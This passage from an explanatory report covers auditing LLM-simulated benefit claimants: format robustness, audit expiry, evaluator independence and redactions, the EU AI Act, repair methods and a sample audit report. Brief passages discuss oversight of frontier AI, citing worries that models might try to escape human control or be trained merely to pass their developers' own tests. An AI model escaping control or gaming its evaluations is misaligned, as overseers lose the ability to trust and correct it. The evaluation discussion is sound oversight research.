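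The effect also appeared against a program that always cooperated, where a single defection could not set off rounds of retaliation and exaggerate the difference. Against this program, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. That is the largest gap the game allows against such an opponent, so the agents with the table must have defected in practically every round and those with the paragraph in practically none.

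This should worry the benefits agency, whose reviewers read profiles of about 150 words of prose. If the vendor later converted the profiles to tables to save money, the facts would not change and the reviewers' verdicts on the content would still apply, but the agents might behave quite differently with the chatbot.

Other settings mattered less. A moral framing of the instructions made agents more cooperative, while changing how they saw the game's history usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54 to 57 percent. How often agents were active and how much they remembered made no significant difference.

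Ye and colleagues sort the settings worth varying into a list called TRAILS. It separates changes to the simulation itself, such as the model, the agents' attributes and the rules of interaction, from changes to how the same information appears in the prompt. For the agency, a selection might be:

| Setting | What staff could vary |
|---|---|
| Model | The current one, its successor and one from another company |
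| Profile format | Prose, list or table |
| Order of information | Disability first or last |
| Wording | "Limited English" or "speaks some English" |
| Task instructions | "Fill in the form" or "find out what you can claim" |
| Conversation history | The full transcript or only the last few turns |
| Environment | A patient chatbot or one that times out after ten minutes |

Some of these changes should affect the results. A chatbot that times out is harder to use, so more agents should give up. When Ye and colleagues started the social network with slightly more connections between like-minded agents, the share of like-minded interactions rose from 46 to 54 percent. This turned a mostly mixed network into a mostly divided one, but it isn't a flaw, because real networks also differ in this way. A result that holds under only some of these conditions is limited in scope, whereas one that changes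 because a paragraph became a table is an artefact of the software.

The environment row is easy to neglect. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that institutions, incentives and access to information often shape what people do more than conversation does. An agent that talks only to the chatbot never has to queue at the library, run out of phone credit or stop to feed a child. If these things make real claimants give up, even a perfectly robust simulation will miss them.

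### How much to vary

Testing every combination of settings would be expensive, since even three options for each of the seven settings in the table would give 2,187 combinations. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything, and suggest choosing the settings most likely to affect the claim, trying more than two versions of each and using models from several companies. They also recommend a modest check for a simulation that only suggests an idea, a stronger one for a simulation that explains why something happens, and the strongest for one that guides policy. The agency's decision about where to keep staff on the telephones belongs in the last category.

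The agency could start with the current setup and change one setting at a time. With three options per setting, this takes 15 runs, or 7,500 conversations at 500 agents per run, which is fewer than the full simulation requires. If about 38 percent of agents ask for an adviser, two runs can differ by roughly 6 points by chance, so only larger differences deserve attention. Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination, so staff should add a few runs that change several settings together.

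Before the runs, staff should write down the claim and which results would count as preserving it. The claim that people with limited English ask for an adviser more often than others might hold under every change, even if the claim that 91 percent of them ask for one does not. In that case, the agency could use the first claim and drop the second. It would still need the comparison with real people, because a stereotype can also hold under every change.

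### Why an audit expires

The effect of the profile's format varied greatly between models. The gap was 76 points with GPT-5.2, about 77 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter, and would have been badly wrong if it then switched to GPT-5.2.

An audit applies only to the combination of model, prompts, settings and data that was tested. AI companies likewise evaluate a specific version of a model, and the agency should record the version just as precisely. A product name isn't enough, because the vendor may update the model behind it. Staff can keep 500 profiles and a few tasks as a fixed test and rerun it after every change. If the results change by more than chance would explain, staff also have to repeat the comparison with real people.

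Testing only the finished product has limits too. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a model shortly before release misses problems that arise earlier, during training or internal use. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Synthetic agents are much less dangerous than these models, but their faults can also start before the finished text, as with the website forms behind the Down syndrome profiles.

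### Thresholds that two teams read differently

AI companies increasingly say in advance what test result would make them add safeguards or delay a model. This makes it harder for them to redefine failure after seeing the results. The agency's specification sets a limit for missing groups for the same reason. But a threshold works poorly if people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

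In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The agency's limit on missing groups is less open to such disputes, because anyone can count a group's agents and compare the total with half the expected number. The limit "no more than 5 percent of profiles are stereotyped" is more like Anthropic's case. To make it usable, the agency has to specify the rubric, the reviewers and what happens when they disagree.

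Model evaluation is still too immature for the agency to simply copy. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' own tests. Developers of synthetic agents could create the same problem by adjusting a generator until it passes the agency's checks, so staff should withhold some of the human data from the vendor.

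### Access and redactions

A developer that reviews its own product knows it best but also has a reason to pass it. The vendor that sells the 10,000 agents has this conflict of interest, and so do agency staff who have promised a launch date. Local Law 144 excludes auditors who helped develop or use the software or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, though the company under audit normally chooses and pays its auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

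In autumn 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe OpenAI's terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length.

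| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories and decides what belongs there | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
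| Other limits on publishing | No veto over findings | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to report what employees said | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI gives evaluators less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

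Even when evaluators have deep access, the public may see little of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence behind them. Redactions don't always matter this much. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that nothing left out was important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

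The right to disclose the effect of redactions is probably the most useful term for the agency to copy. A vendor may reasonably want to keep its prompts secret, but the auditors need to read them. They should be able to write, for example, that they found a fault in the generator's instructions but are not allowed to quote it. The contract should also let them publish the fault rate for each group and talk to the people who wrote the generator. If the vendor refuses a request, the auditors should report the refusal, as Transluce plans to do with OpenAI.

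Auditors need competence and a consistent method as well as independence. Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face said in October, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An independent auditor who only reads ten profiles and forms a good impression is less useful than a vendor's employee who completes every step of the audit and publishes the data.

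### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or evaluates whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
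- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. All these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

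Simulated respondents aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company that asks 10,000 agents about toothpaste has no duties under Article 14. An agency that uses agents only to plan its staffing most likely has none either, because the simulation isn't used to make decisions about individuals. The invented agency is also in Britain, where the Act doesn't apply to a purely domestic service.

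The chatbot is harder to classify because its risk level depends on what it does. If an agency in an EU country used one to decide claims, it would clearly be high-risk. A chatbot that only explains the rules probably wouldn't be, and one that tells claimants what they are entitled to is somewhere in between. If the chatbot is high-risk, Article 14 would cover the staff who supervise it, but not the people who read synthetic profiles before the launch. The recommendation to keep a human in the loop when using generated agents resembles Article 14, but it applies to the synthetic profiles before launch rather than to the chatbot in use.

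Article 10 of the Act may be more relevant. It requires the data used to train or test many high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If a developer tested a high-risk chatbot on simulated claimants, the conversations could arguably count as testing data, and under-representing some groups of claimants would then be a legal problem. The Act mentions synthetic data but doesn't say whether simulated people can represent real ones or how to check.

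New York City's rules for Local Law 144 allow an audit with test data when an employer lacks enough historical data about applicants, provided that the published summary explains how the auditor obtained or generated the data. The rules don't appear to exclude test applicants written by a language model, and they set no standard for how closely test applicants must resemble real ones.

Neither law specifies how many profiles people should read, who should read them or how much stereotyping is too much. An agency that wants such requirements has to write them into its own specification and its contract with the vendor.

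## Repairing the agents, limiting their use or rejecting them

The benefits agency's audit has found three problems: the set contains 40 young disabled agents instead of 200, about 563 of the 10,000 profiles are faulty, and on one task the agents with limited English ask for an adviser 29 percentage points more often than real people do. The last step is to decide what to do about each one. Weights or new agents can correct the size of a group, but not what its members say. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) calls the first kind of error "wrong WHO" and the second "wrong WHAT". A team that confuses them will pick a repair that can't work.

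### Weighting 40 agents up to 200

The quickest repair for the shortage of young disabled agents is to count each of the 40 five times. This raises their share from 0.4 percent to the correct 2 percent, so regional totals include them in the right proportion.

Weighting can make 40 young disabled agents count as 200, but it can't add the kinds of people missing from the 40. If one young disabled person in a hundred is a deaf parent, a set of 200 would contain about two, while a set of 40 would probably contain none. Weighting also multiplies caricatures. If the model wrote ten of the 40 as brave young people who inspire everyone, those ten now count as 50.

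The usual measure of what weighting costs is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 40 agents this is 200² / (40 × 25), or 40, so the weights have added no information.

After staff adjust the weights of the other agents to match, the effective sample size for the whole set is about 9,370 out of 10,000. Tigre and Souto's default rule treats anything above 10 percent of the original number as adequate, so the set would pass easily. But this figure doesn't show how many actual agents each group has, so staff should check those counts.

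Generating new agents is better, once staff know why some were missing. If a model has been inferring disability from age, a program should instead assign disability at random, using the census rate for each age group. Asking a model for 160 young disabled people would also restore the number, but every prompt would then focus on disability, which makes caricature more likely. Reviewers then have to read some of the new profiles, because these could be near-copies of the old ones. Weights are still sensible for small corrections, such as from 1,960 agents to 1,800.

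### Rewriting caricatures

Reviewers found 32 faulty profiles among the 300 they read. If staff rewrote those 32 by hand, the sample would look perfect, but about 531 faulty profiles would remain in the set. Staff have to change the generator's prompts, source material or model instead.

Telling the model not to stereotype is an unreliable repair. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer as 100 participants in Understanding Society, a long-running British household survey. They measured the gap between how varied the models' answers were within each group and how varied the human answers were. An instruction against stereotyping widened this gap by 6 and 9 percent in two models and narrowed it by 1 percent in the third.

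Participants' real life histories worked better. The gap shrank by 18 to 23 percent when the prompt included relevant events that participants had reported in earlier years, and by 25 to 37 percent when the researchers also trained a small add-on to the model for each person. Most of the gap remained either way, but the agency could reasonably pay some residents for their life histories and use these, with permission, in place of details that a model invents.

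The wording of the prompt matters too. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine prompt formats on five open models and 15 groups (five ethnic groups, each with men, women and non-binary people). The formats combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of indicating the group. A prompt could tell the model that it is a Hispanic woman, tell it to think of one, or present her details as answers she has given in an interview. It could name the group in ordinary words, list it like a survey entry, or only hint at it with a name such as Ms. Garcia.

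The models then wrote self-descriptions, and the researchers counted each group's marked words. The table gives their regression estimates. The starting point is a plain instruction that names the group, averaged over all 15 groups.

| Model | Marked words at the start | Change with a name | Change with the interview format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | −18.9 | −15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | −14.2 | −11.6 |
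| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 10 | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9 | −4.5 | −3.5 |

Using names roughly halved the count in every model, and the interview format reduced it nearly as much. Both also reduced the differences between groups. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern agents had the most stereotyped descriptions overall. In the most striking case, OLMo 2 32B wrote 99 percent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when told to think of a Hispanic person, compared with 0.5 percent when given a surname instead.

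Some of the improvement may come from models failing to identify the group. One model portrayed Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was supposed to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Lutz and colleagues also had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a format had removed too much.

The effect on survey answers was much smaller. Names made little difference to how well the agents matched real opinions, and the interview format helped slightly in four of the five models. With most formats, Gemma and the larger Llama did as badly as random answers or worse. A repair that makes profiles read better may therefore leave the answers almost as inaccurate as before.

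With some wordings, the interview format also made Gemma drop the role of a non-binary person in up to 100 percent of cases, either by refusing or by answering as an AI assistant. If the generator discards such responses, the repair will remove a whole group, so staff should repeat the counts. The agency would probably still choose the interview format over names, because a surname can't show that somebody rents a flat or cares for a parent. But the study covered only ethnicity and gender, so staff would have to run their own tests of the format on simulated carers.

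### Testing a repair on something new

If staff give the model a list of marked words to avoid, "resilience" might disappear from the profiles, only for the same agents to "never give up". The profiles would contain fewer marked words, but a reader would notice no difference. Staff therefore need to test a repair on newly generated agents, with at least one measure that they didn't use while making it.

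Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, show that a single measure can mislead. They had four open models answer questions on values and personality as people from several countries, using three kinds of profile. Profiles with many randomly drawn attributes usually matched each country's real answers best, but they preserved only 14 to 59 percent of the real divergence between countries. Prompts that gave only the country exaggerated the divergence, to between 184 and 501 percent of the human level. A team that selected the method with the best match would have used the one that erased the most cultural difference.

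The richly detailed profiles flattened the differences between countries partly because every agent's attributes came from the same pool, whether the agent was Indian or Australian. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that two countries could swap answers without changing the score on the new measure.

Trying many repairs creates another problem, because the results depend on which setup a researcher chooses. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared 252 combinations of model, settings and prompts on the same two psychological scales. Combinations that did well on one criterion, such as ranking people correctly, often did poorly on another, such as matching the spread of their answers. Repeating a published study with 66 defensible combinations produced correlations between human and synthetic patterns that ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

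If staff try 20 useless repairs and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. They should therefore use half of the human data to choose a repair and test it once on the other half.

### Limiting the questions

Some faults will remain after every repair, and the agency can then restrict what it asks the agents. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to which questions are safer. The researchers built agents from the background and earlier answers of people in a Dutch survey panel, then compared the agents' answers with those people's later answers. They gave each of three models four different amounts of information, and each of the two tests covered 500 people.

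In the main test, the agents gave a person's exact answer 54 percent of the time at best, compared with 48 percent for a model that knew nothing about the person. They improved much more on the overall distribution of answers, where the Jensen–Shannon measure of distance from the human distribution fell from 0.53 to 0.30. But when the researchers sorted people into types by their answers, the agents almost never reproduced the types.

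Agents did best on questions that most people answer the same way and for people whose answers were common, but a model that always gave the most common answer would also do well on these. They did worst on questions with varied answers and for people who gave rare ones. They did better on family, politics and religion than on leisure, personality and social life, which depend more on individual experience.

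Jia and colleagues found similar accuracy across gender, age and household stage. They didn't compare accuracy by income or education, so their result is consistent with the earlier findings that models do worse for people with low incomes or little education.

By this guide, the agency could ask its agents whether most people in the region own a smartphone. It shouldn't ask them who gives up halfway through a form, because the answer depends on experience, and the unusual cases matter most.

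Unreliable agents can still suggest what to investigate, but they may overlook some problems. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), for example, LLM agents often followed security advice too strictly. The benefits agency's agents might refuse to enter their bank details where real claimants would do so without hesitation, and staff would then miss a privacy problem.

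### Correcting the agents with a human sample

For a question that needs a number, the agency can combine the agents with a sample of people. It gives each person in the sample a matching agent with the same attributes, and calculates

corrected estimate = average of all agents + average of (person's answer − matching agent's answer)

Suppose 91 percent of all the agents with limited English ask for an adviser. In a random sample of 200 real people with limited English, 62 percent do, compared with 93 percent of their matching agents. The corrected estimate is 91 + (62 − 93), or 60 percent. This removes the agents' 31-point error and leaves them contributing only a two-point reduction to the sample's 62 percent, because the agents matched to the sample ask for an adviser slightly more often than the agents overall.

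That adjustment is useful only if the model can tell who needs more help. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give an approximate formula for the benefit:

effective number of people = n / (1 − R²)

Here n is the number of people in the sample and R² is the share of the variation between people that the agents predict. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study correlated at about 0.2 with their human counterparts, which gives an R² of 0.04. With twins that accurate, a sample of 200 people would be as informative as a sample of 208 people without twins.

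Wei and Zhu's own results are similar. Over 83 questions from two large US surveys, the best language models increased the effective sample by less than 3 percent on average, while ordinary statistical models trained on earlier survey data increased it by 7 to 12 percent. Language models have an advantage on new questions, which have no earlier answers to learn from. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 of those answers.

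*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding synthetic agents to a sample of 100 people made it as useful as a sample of 101 to 114 people. Without correction, the average error of the synthetic estimates was between 35 and 86 percent, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 human answers reduced it to between 3 and 5 percent, but the human answers accounted for most of this improvement. A random sample of 100 people is unbiased without any agents, and the correction gave the synthetic answers average weights of only 0.05 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

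A gain of 3 percent on a sample of 200 people is equivalent to interviewing six more people, which would cost far less than building and auditing 10,000 agents. Once the agency has tested a task on enough people, it doesn't need agents to estimate the result. If it already has the agents, the correction costs almost nothing, but it can't be applied to a different task that no person has tried.

A single correction for everyone can make estimates for some groups worse. In Krsteski and colleagues' data on diet, it reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but increased the error for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. The agency's agents with limited English ask for help too often, and its agents who are carers and rent ask too rarely, so no shared correction could fix both.

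The correction also assumes that the sample represents the group. If people who distrust chatbots decline to test one, the agency will underestimate how many give up. When Tigre and Souto simulated this kind of refusal, their 95 percent ranges contained the true value at most 0.2 percent of the time.

### The case for refusing to simulate

Tigre and Souto recommend rejecting the agents for a group altogether when different models rank the groups in contradictory ways, or when the agents' answers rise where people's fall. They also point out that tests without human data can justify rejecting agents but never trusting them.

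Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that accuracy isn't enough. A simulation of immigrants could help a government improve its services or plan more effective deportations. Agents that reveal which claimants give up on a form could help a later government design one that makes them give up. More accurate agents would make this easier, so an audit for realism doesn't protect against such misuse.

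They set three conditions for simulations that inform policy:

- Developers and officials must not present simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings. If they can't check the results against what members of a group report, they should leave that group out and say so prominently.
- The people simulated must take part. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, help validate it, and get the results in plain language with a formal chance to contest them.
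- Somebody must be accountable. The record should name who made each important decision, the organisation that commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation, and affected people need a way to seek redress.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and how it has performed in use. They worry that a rough estimate becomes the baseline for later decisions once it is in an official document. This seems likely to happen with the agency's figure of 91 percent, which would be easy to use in a budget for interpreters.

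The argument for using imperfect agents is that some of their findings are easy to check. In *WhatIf* (2026), a simulation helped experts notice that an exit plan could be inaccessible to wheelchair users. They could confirm this by inspecting the route, however unrealistic the simulated people were. Even obvious errors can help. According to *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, emergency planners who saw errors in a simulation explained what would really happen, revealing knowledge that nobody had written down.

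The same is true of the agency's chatbot. If it tells an agent that full-time carers can't claim a benefit, an adviser can look up the rule, whether or not the agent was a caricature. Refusing to use agents for this would leave real claimants to discover the mistakes. But nobody can look up whether 22 percent of carers will ask for help, and real people in a group may have a lot of trouble even if the agents representing them had none.

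The three conditions are therefore reasonable for any figure about a group, but too demanding for a simple search for mistakes. Luo and colleagues would count every difference between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the simulation, which goes too far because the reports can also be wrong.

### The agency's audit report

The agency repairs its generator, then tests it on new profiles and held-out human data. Both the agency and the report are invented.

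| Item | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use the agents to find the chatbot's mistakes. Do not use them to estimate how many people in any group will have problems. |
| What the auditors tested | Version 2 of the agents, April 2027: 10,000 in real proportions and 500 in difficult situations. The appendix lists the model version, prompts, settings and profile format. |
| Missing groups | Version 1 had 40 young disabled agents instead of 200. Version 2 has 193. No reference data exist for disabled people who live alone and speak limited English. |
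| Faulty profiles | Reviewers found faults in 3 percent of the profiles in a new sample, weighted by group size. They had caught 60 percent of the faults in their own test, so the true rate is probably about 5 percent. |
| Comparison with people | Agents with limited English still ask for an adviser too often, by 22 points. Carers who rent ask too rarely, by 17 points. |
| Mistakes found | The agents exposed 14 wrong answers by the chatbot. Benefits advisers confirmed each one against the rules. |
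| Permitted uses | Looking for wrong answers, trying out new wording and choosing what to test with real people. |
| Forbidden uses | Forecasting claims, setting staff numbers, or declaring the chatbot safe for a group because its agents had no trouble. |
| Telephone staffing | The agency will use the results from the 800 residents who did the same tasks. |
| Triggers for a new audit | Any change to the model, prompts or profile format; a new use, region or language; new benefit rules or census data; a serious mistake that real users find and the agents missed; or 12 months without an audit. |
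| Responsibility | The report names the manager who approved the decision and the outside auditor who controlled the tests. Residents can read it in plain English or Polish and contest it, and the agency must reply within 30 days. |

The agency would have rejected the agents entirely if they had found no mistakes beyond those the 800 residents had already exposed. It would also have rejected them if the vendor had refused to show the auditors its prompts, because nobody could then have said what had changed between versions.
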